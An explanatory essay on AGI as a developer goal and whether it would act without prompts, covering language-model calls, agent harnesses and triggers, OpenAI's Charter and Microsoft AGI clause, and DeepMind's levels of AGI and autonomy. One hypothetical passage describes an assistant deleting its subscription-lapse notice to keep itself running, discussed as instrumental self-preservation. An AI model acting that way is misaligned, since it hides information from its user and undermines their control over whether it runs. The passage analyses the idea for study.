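# Artificial general intelligence as the stated goal of AI developers, and whether it would act without prompts

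## What AGI, a prompt and acting without prompts mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which does one kind of work, an AGI could do almost any work that people do with their minds, including work its builders never planned for. Several large AI developers say they intend to build one. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites such statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek.

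Some definitions of AGI describe only what the system can do, while others also require it to work on its own, as OpenAI's Charter does with the phrase "highly autonomous systems". Someone who starts from a definition that includes autonomy may well conclude that an AGI would act without prompts, meaning that it would not wait for a user to type a request. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a prompt and what the system would have to do without one.

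### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried mainly about an arms race in self-replicating factories, which he thought AGI would speed up. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to resemble the brain or be "conscious", as long as they could replace people at jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He foresaw a war machine that would run itself but would still be started by a person, one that "can be ordered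 into action without delay or resistance".

The term reached AI research by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

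In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), Goertzel and Pennachin made autonomy part of the idea from the start. Their preface describes AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown when they were built. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they go further and want software that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". They criticise SOAR, a well-known program for modelling human problem-solving, as a "disembodied problem-solving tool" with no "real autonomy".

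That requirement never became fixed. Wang and Goertzel's rough description of AGI in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later collection, treats intelligence as a "general-purpose capability" that extends to fundamentally new areas, and doesn't mention self-control. According to a Temple University page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, about 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. They did not agree on a definition, but they did agree that intelligence was worth studying as a whole.

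In the twenty years since, the word has spread well beyond that group and its meaning has loosened further. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human abilities), or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Autonomy could be a third dimension, since a general and capable system might still do nothing until someone prompts it.

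### What happens during a prompt

The systems that developers now put forward as steps towards AGI have language models at their core. A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The prompt is all the text that goes in. A user's question is usually only part of it, because the software around the model adds instructions from the developer, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents that seem relevant. An answer then comes about as follows:

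1. A program cuts the prompt into tokens, $x_1$ to $x_t$, and passes them to the model.
2. The model is a very large fixed calculation. It combines the tokens with billions of stored numbers, the weights, and produces a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $P(x_{t+1}=i \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. After "The meeting is on", the token "Tuesday" might get 0.3 and "fire" 0.001.
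4. The program picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text.
5. The program runs the calculation again on the longer text. It goes on until it picks a special token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a length limit.

The weights come from training. As Musser explains, the basic task in training is to predict the next word of a passage, which requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world. Developers then train the model further so that its most likely continuations are useful answers.

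The calculation stops after the last token, and nothing runs in the model until the next message arrives. The model does not track how long the wait has been. The same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences, a second later or a year later. A chat feels continuous because the program resends the earlier messages with each new one. Recent models write out long "reasoning" before they answer, but this consists of more tokens within the same call, so the calculation still stops when the answer ends.

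No language model of this kind, then, can literally act without a prompt. Better weights change the output of a call, but something outside the model still has to make the call. The caller need not be a person, and when people say a model acted "unprompted", they usually mean that no person made the call.

### Loops and triggers

A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by writing a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The prompt includes a list of tools, such as a calendar search or a command that sends email, with a format for using each. When the model's output contains a line in that format, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until an output contains no tool request or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

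The harness greatly affects what the whole system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) observes that the same model can have a very different profile as an agent depending on its tools and environment. For example, a model that can only recommend a share purchase may have the same weights as one that can place the order.

The distinction between a program that runs when called and one that keeps going is much older than language models. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) did not count a payroll program as an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it does not persist over time. It "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". They thought a spell checker that corrected mistakes as a person typed might well be an agent. A bare language model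 fails both tests, as the payroll program does. Running the model in a loop lets it pass them, at least for as long as a task lasts, because the result of each action becomes part of the next input.

In the simplest case, a person starts the loop by typing a request. A trigger can also start it with nobody present. A trigger is a rule in the harness that sends the model a prompt at a set time, such as seven each morning, or after a set event, such as the arrival of a message. The prompt usually consists of instructions that a person wrote weeks before, plus any new message. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month" would have the "degree of independence" required by one of the definitions they were reviewing, but they left the question open.

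Computers have run jobs on timers for decades, and the assistants that companies now sell as always-on use the same kind of trigger. An agent can also set triggers for itself if the harness gives it a scheduling tool. For example, if it outputs "run again on Friday at nine", the harness calls it again then. Someone watching only on Friday would see the system start working with no one near it, but the log would contain a chain of calls going back to something a person typed.

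### Steps, starts and goals

An assistant that manages an inbox can act without prompts in three quite different ways.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Decline my invitations for Thursday." The assistant searches the inbox and finds three. It then checks the calendar, which the user did not mention, finds that one of the meetings has moved to Friday, and declines only the other two. The calendar check is an *unprompted step*, an action the assistant takes within an assigned task without further instruction. Any useful agent takes many such steps, because an agent that needed an instruction for each one would save its user little work.

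Now suppose the user wrote, a month ago, "Keep an eye on my inbox and deal with anything urgent." At three in the morning, an airline emails to say the user's flight is cancelled. The message sets off a trigger, the harness calls the model, and the assistant books a seat on the next flight while the user sleeps. The booking is an *unprompted start*, a task begun without a request for it at that time. The user had given a standing instruction, a general request made once that lets the agent start tasks later, but hadn't asked for this booking and may not have wanted it.

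The line between taking a step in a task and starting a new one is not perfectly sharp. The whole month of watching could be called a single task, with the booking as a step in it. Which it is depends on how much the instruction left open. "Rebook me if flight 212 is cancelled" settles almost everything in advance, while "Deal with anything urgent" leaves the assistant to find the tasks as well as do them. The wider the instruction, the less the user's request explains what the assistant does.

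In the last case, the assistant's provider emails the user that the subscription is about to lapse, and the assistant deletes the message. No one told it to keep itself running, but the deletion may have been a means to its assigned work, because an assistant that has been switched off cannot sort mail. Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, an aim pursued only because it helps to reach another aim. An *unprompted goal* is an aim that no person gave the system and that does not merely serve an aim someone gave it. Telling which of the two this was would require taking the assigned work away. If the user had already said that the inbox no longer needed sorting, and the assistant still deleted the notice, the task would not explain the deletion, and an aim of the assistant's own would become more plausible. It would not be certain, since a misread instruction or a habit left over from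 training could produce the same deletion. The distinction also does not measure harm, since the user loses the notice either way.

Researchers on software agents drew much the same distinction in the 1990s. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is relational, meaning that a system is autonomous from something or someone. He treated autonomy from the environment's stimuli separately from autonomy from other agents. Within the second kind, he distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns carrying out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns having goals of one's own. The assistant that checks the calendar has some executive autonomy. Booking the flight requires more, because the assistant must also recognise that there is a job to do, but the aim still comes from the user. Only an assistant with an unprompted goal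 would have full motivational autonomy.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as one that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Of the seven definitions of an agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, this is the only one that refers to the agent's own agenda; others refer to meeting "design objectives" or accomplishing specific tasks. But Franklin and Graesser allow the agenda to be one that somebody designed in, and they accept that a thermostat qualifies. A thermostat's agenda is its own in that it acts on it unaided, though a person chooses the temperature. The test for an unprompted goal is stricter, because the goal must not have come from a person. If a developer deliberately trains a model to be helpful, helpfulness is an aim that a person gave it, even if no user ever mentions it. An aim that emerged from training without anyone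 intending it would count as unprompted.

A writer who uses the word "autonomy" could mean any of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. The grades measure how much supervision a system needs, not who started the work. A programming agent that works unchecked for two days on one typed request could therefore rank high without ever having started a task, while an assistant that starts work whenever an email arrives but asks permission before each reply would rank low.

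### Four forms of the claim

People who say that AGI would act without prompts do not all give the same reason, and the claim comes in four forms.

- AGI acts without prompts by definition, because autonomy is part of what the word means and a system that lacked it would have to go by another name.
- Companies will make AGI act without prompts, because customers will pay more for work that nobody has to request and supervise piece by piece.
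- High capability brings it about, because a system able enough to plan and pursue complex goals over long periods will start to take the initiative or form aims of its own, whether or not its builders meant it to.
- Acting without prompts is a test that today's systems fail, because they wait for someone to ask, and so they are not yet AGI however well they answer.

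## How OpenAI wrote autonomy into its definition of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It intends to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else build it.

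For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether a system met this definition or a later version of it, so the definition's vagueness had commercial consequences.

### The Charter's definition, part by part

The words "highly autonomous" rule out a system that does well only while a person steers it. A chatbot that drafted better contracts than most lawyers, but only when a lawyer asked the right questions and caught the mistakes, wouldn't count. OpenAI sets no threshold for "highly", and the phrase leaves open how long the system must work alone and whether a person may start it.

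The rest of the definition gives a better idea of how much autonomy AGI would need, because the system has to do people's jobs. An accountant whose employer has told her to keep the books decides for herself which invoices to check first. A system that needed an instruction for each of these unprompted steps could hardly outperform her. When she notices that a supplier has billed the firm twice, she opens a dispute without being asked. A system that did her whole job would have to make unprompted starts of this kind too. But she did not choose the goal of having accurate books, which came with the job. Most paid work is like this, so a system could outperform people at most of it without ever having an unprompted goal.

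OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems". Read literally, it would count a collection of specialised programs, such as one for law and another for bookkeeping, if together they covered most work. When OpenAI later explained how its board would decide that AGI had arrived, VentureBeat reported, it used the singular "a highly autonomous system", which requires one system to cover all of that work.

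"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans or what counts as performing better. The comparison could be with an average bookkeeper or the best in the country, working alone or already using AI. A translation program that makes more mistakes than a professional, at a thousandth of the price, would outperform the professional if judged on cost but not if judged on quality.

"Most economically valuable work" needs a unit of measurement. Suppose office work makes up 40 percent of a country's working hours but 60 percent of its wages. A system that beat people at all office work and nothing else would meet the definition by wages but not by hours. If physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing count, AGI may also need robots, which the Charter does not mention.

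### Later wordings

Within a year or so, two of OpenAI's founders and leaders, Brockman and Sutskever, were describing AGI differently. *The OpenAI Mission*, their 2019 post, changes the Charter's "highly autonomous" systems to "automated systems" and keeps the rest of the definition. An automated system, such as a dishwasher, does work that people would otherwise do, but "automated" suggests less independence than "autonomous".

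The two founders still wanted AGI to have a good deal of independence. They imagined a computer system that would do many kinds of work "with minimal human input", and they compared it to a hyper-effective company. But they also listed the danger of AGI "pursuing goals misspecified by its operator", which implies that a person would set its goals even if it decided how to pursue them.

OpenAI (2019) went further in this direction that July, in a statement under Brockman's name announcing Microsoft's first investment. It described AGI as "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach", and wanted it to work with people on problems such as climate change. A tool does nothing until someone uses it, so this AGI sounds less independent than the one in the Charter.

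By 2023 OpenAI had dropped autonomy from its definition of AGI. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, it defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and its *About* page uses the same words today. A system that answered every question better than any person, and did nothing between questions, would meet this definition but not the Charter's. OpenAI (2025) also left autonomy out of an April court filing, which defined AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans".

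OpenAI has kept the Charter's definition alongside the newer one, so the change of wording doesn't necessarily mean a change of plan. Citing "OpenAI's definition" can't settle whether AGI must act without prompts, though, because the company has several definitions that differ on this point.

### The argument for building it

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* is OpenAI's fullest public case for pursuing AGI. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

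1. AGI could bring enormous benefits. It could make the world richer, speed up scientific discovery and give everyone help with almost any mental task.
2. It would also bring serious risks of misuse, accidents and social disruption. OpenAI says it will act as if these risks were existential, meaning that they could end or permanently ruin humanity's future.
3. Because the benefits are so great, a permanent halt to development is neither possible nor desirable.
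4. Society and developers therefore have to find out how to build AGI well. Theory will not be enough, because things often turn out more strangely in practice than anyone expected.
5. The best way to learn is to release a series of gradually more powerful systems, so that people can find problems and adapt while the stakes are low.

The argument for AGI rests mostly on its benefits. Brockman and Sutskever give the example of a network of computerised doctors that together gain more clinical experience than any human doctor could and offer cheap, accurate diagnoses to everyone. If AGI could do that, the case for having it is strong. It is less clear that such benefits require much autonomy, since a computerised doctor can wait for a patient to describe a symptom, and someone who wants help with a mental task can ask for it. Scientific research is the best counterexample, because a long project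 involves thousands of small decisions that no one could dictate in advance, and OpenAI thinks that accelerating science may matter more than everything else AGI does. But this only justifies a system that takes many unprompted steps within a project people have chosen, not one with goals of its own.

The case for gradual release is that if a laboratory releases weaker systems on the way to AGI, users can find faults early and governments have time to write rules. If it kept its systems secret until it had a very powerful one, everybody else would encounter it all at once, and there might be no second chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI still holds this view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure of the social effects. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says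 it led OpenAI to discover the strategy of gradual release.

Gradual release is meant to allow time for adjustment, but a successful product attracts money and competitors, which can speed up development and shorten that time. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2023 essay that its releases could accelerate "an unsafe race", and promises to change its plans if the dangers of releasing come to outweigh the advantages, but it does not say how anyone would tell. The strategy also works only if the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. Developers learn little about what goes wrong with long plans from a system that can't yet carry one out.

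OpenAI gives weaker reasons for not stopping. It believes a permanent halt is neither desirable nor possible because the benefits are so large. Stopping would give up those benefits, but they make a halt impossible only if so many people want them that no agreement to stop could hold, and OpenAI does not argue for that in the essay. It also argues only against stopping "forever", so someone who wants a ten-year pause can accept everything it says here, because the benefits would still come later. OpenAI expects that AGI developers may have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and it suggests that the most advanced ones might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The real disagreement is over how much harm a delay would do, for instance by leaving diseases uncured in the meantime, and how much it would reduce the risk.

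Even if someone should build AGI, OpenAI needs a separate reason to build it itself. The Charter argues that a company can't influence AGI's effects on society through advocacy alone, so it has to be at the cutting edge. The 2023 essay adds that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. But any other laboratory could make the same arguments, and if they all act on them, the result is a race.

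OpenAI foresaw this problem in the Charter and promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would presumably judge both the odds and the other project's values, which gives it a lot of discretion. Altman does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes any further.

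### The five-stage scale and the automated researcher

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its employees a way of tracking progress that did not depend on any definition of AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes its five levels:

- Level 1: chatbots that hold a conversation.
- Level 2: "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
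- Level 3: agents, which can take actions.
- Level 4: AI that can help with inventions.
- Level 5: AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

Executives reportedly told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman points out that the term AGI does not appear on the scale, so AGI could arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or beyond.

On this scale, a system can reach Level 2 by answering questions and doesn't have to act autonomously until Level 3. Level 5 recalls Brockman and Sutskever's comparison with a company. A system at that level would have to start many tasks unprompted, because organisations constantly find new things to do without waiting for their owners to ask, though they can still have a purpose that their founders gave them.

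OpenAI's present goal is narrower. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had already reached an earlier stage, an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. It takes unprompted steps on tasks that someone has assigned. An automated researcher would presumably also choose some of its own experiments, as a human researcher does within a programme that an employer funds.

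### The AGI clause

A definition as open as the Charter's can serve as a statement of purpose for a long time without causing trouble, but OpenAI and Microsoft also put it in a contract.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, which VentureBeat and Goldman both quote, the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. This exclusion let OpenAI raise money from early systems without handing AGI to a single company, in keeping with its Charter's promise to spread the benefits of AGI widely and avoid concentrating power unduly.

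The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A brief news post, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, reports that the 36-page agreement uses the Charter's definition, but in the singular. The trial did little to clarify what the definition means. The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments that the judge had told the jury the case was about broken promises, and had barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

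The definition was a poor contractual test. Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it and Microsoft to deny it. Neither company had a measurement that could show who was right.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have looked for a criterion that was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the work-based definition, and notes that OpenAI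 was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion figure has a certain logic because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. Once its systems could earn enough to cover everything it had promised them, investors would have no further financial claim. But as a test of AGI, the figure measures something quite different from the Charter's definition. A sufficiently popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without ever starting a task on its own, while a highly autonomous system might earn little if competitors offered similar ones cheaply. The test also required judgement, because it depended on whether systems had "the ability to generate" the profits, and the two companies could still have argued about a forecast.

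The next revision came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Fortune (2025), negotiations with Microsoft had been the main obstacle, and Microsoft won significant concessions. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the experts or give the standard they would apply. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

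The change to Microsoft's licence mattered more than the panel, although the panel attracted attention. The licence would now run through 2032 and include models that OpenAI built after reaching AGI, subject to safety conditions. The clause's main purpose had been to keep such models from Microsoft, so OpenAI had given up that purpose six months before the clause itself disappeared. The terms that still depended on AGI mostly concerned money and exclusivity.

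On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April they announced a new agreement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of terms, which does not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a software developer who had followed the AGI clause through its versions, took this phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in force, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Neither company said so outright, but comparing the old and new terms supports his reading.

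| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

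The April announcements do not cover the research methods, so their status is unresolved. Everywhere else in the table, a fixed date has replaced AGI or AGI no longer makes a difference. Brockman's later talk of an "AGI era" therefore did not affect any of the terms the companies announced in April.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

In 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal because an explosion is impossible to miss and the bomb changed the world at once. They argued that no particular level of ability marks a sharp change in AI's effects on the world, and that any given system's effects will take decades to spread through the economy, as those of electricity and computers did. In their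 view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

They object more specifically to the Charter's definition, arguing that testing a system in isolation could not establish whether AI outperforms people at most work. The answer depends partly on what people allow the system to do. However able a system is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. The standard also changes over time, because work that machines do cheaply becomes less valuable and people shift to work that machines don't yet do.

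Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do. They argue that people decide how much autonomy to give a system, and can keep even a very capable one as a tool under human oversight. They think businesses will have good commercial reasons to do so, and that regulation can add to these where necessary. If they are right, high capability alone would not lead AGI to act without prompts.

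The AGI clause complicates the claim that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, a declaration would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, but only because it had agreed to that in a contract with OpenAI. A year later the two companies, which had more reason than anyone to want a workable definition, chose to rely on dates instead.

Someone who thinks AGI is a sensible goal can reply that a goal does not need a clear endpoint. People study French to become fluent, although no one can name the day it happens. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which is close to what its critics say. This is a good defence of AGI as a direction for research, but it does not help anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived.

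Another reply is to choose a more precise milestone. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, wrote in 2026 that it was time to move on from the term AGI. She thinks people who expect AGI to change everything should specify which development would do it and why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. OpenAI's target for 2028 is roughly this kind of milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automation would speed up research without limit, because other bottlenecks would remain, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning if such a speedup begins. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since a system could meet one and still be far from improving itself.

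The disagreement about speed is harder to resolve. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing partly because factory owners had to reorganise their plants around it. A defender of the goal can answer that a highly autonomous system would require much less reorganisation, because it could learn a firm's procedures and fit in as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers, and expect firms to have to test each system carefully and fit it into the way they work. Much therefore depends on autonomy, which OpenAI put first in its 2018 definition and later left out. Firms could adopt an AI system far faster than they adopted electricity if it can find out for itself what a job requires, but adoption would probably be slow, as it was for earlier technologies, if people have to prepare its tasks and check the results.

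## How Google DeepMind separates ability from autonomy

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, rates what an AI system can do on one scale and how independently it works on another. A system could count as AGI with very little autonomy, which is impossible under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had earlier published a formula for intelligence that made a similar separation.

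### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They use "agent" more broadly than AI companies do now, for anything that takes in signals and responds with actions, including a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game. It sends the agent observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter preferred rewards to instructions because a general test can't assume that the agent understands language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

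They call an agent's score its universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
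- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Three simple games show how the sum works. Each has endless rounds, and in each round the agent picks "up" or "down". A correct pick in round $k$ earns a reward of $2^{-k}$, so the first round is worth a half and the second a quarter. In the first game "up" is always correct, and in the second "down" is. In the third, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the correct pick is whichever differs from the agent's previous pick, so the first round gives no reward.

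Two agents play, and both pick "up" first. The alternator then switches between "down" and "up" every turn, whatever happens. The learner repeats any pick that has just earned a reward and switches after any that hasn't. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be longer.

| Game | Shortest program | Weight | Alternator's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
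| Always "down" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Change every time | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.141** | **0.198** |

The learner does worse in the third game, where repeating a successful pick is a mistake, but its total is higher because it adapts to the other two. Legg and Hutter expect a specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the total since it takes a fairly long program to describe.

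The ranking depends on the weights, and would reverse if the third game counted for more than three times as much as each of the others. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 applies this principle, since a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Also, no program can calculate $K$ exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this made it hard to turn the definition into a usable test.

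An agent can score highly without choosing its own goals. The learner settles on "up" in one game and "down" in another because the games' designer chose to reward different things in each. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as fixed in a narrow sense, since it always seeks reward, and flexible in a broad sense, since the environment determines what earns reward. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, just picks the action with the greatest expected future reward.

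Scoring well on the three games does imply some initiative, because none of them comes with instructions and an agent has to find out for itself what raises its score. But the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. A language model likewise produces nothing until something calls it. So an agent could in principle score very well while acting only when called.

### Six principles and a grid

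Legg and Hutter's formula could not tell anyone how close a particular chatbot was to AGI. Sixteen years later, Legg and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical classification. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier formulations of AGI and related ideas, and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.
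- Consider both generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them.
- Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- Count what a system is able to do, even if nobody has put it to use.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, which may not be the easiest to score.
- Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

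The principles do not include autonomy. Morris and colleagues quote the words "highly autonomous" from the Charter's definition but comment only on the economic part. They like that it offers a possible measure. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system has to be in use before it creates any. Under their fourth principle, a system that never left the laboratory could still be AGI.

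The second and sixth principles lead to a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Level 0 covers things that involve no AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
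| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare a system only with adults who can read and write. A general system has to reach the standard on most mental tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share but not quite all. They think Level 2 matches many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition is closer to Level 4.

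Morris and colleagues made the example ratings in September 2023, and a revision in June 2024 still placed no general system above Level 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reported the same for systems from about 2024. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the ratings don't show where current models stand.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares frameworks by how well they could settle disputes about AGI, gives DeepMind's grid high marks for being explicit about the role of autonomy. It gives the grid lower marks for lacking an agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. This leaves much of this to DeepMind, so the company would be applying its own standard if it claimed to have reached Level 2.

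### From tool to agent

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a second scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. They also predict how capable a system must be before each arrangement is likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Ability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | People do everything | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
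| 2. Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person invokes it | Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does some of the parts | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues write that ability "unlocks" autonomy. Suppose an assistant gets each step of a long task right 99 percent of the time and nobody checks its work. It will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only 37 percent of the time. If it gets 99.9 percent of steps right, its chance of completing a hundred without a mistake rises to 90 percent. A more able system can therefore work alone for longer before someone has to step in. It also needs to recognise when a task is beyond its ability, and Morris and colleagues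 think that autonomy levels 3 to 5 may work well only if a system is good at this.

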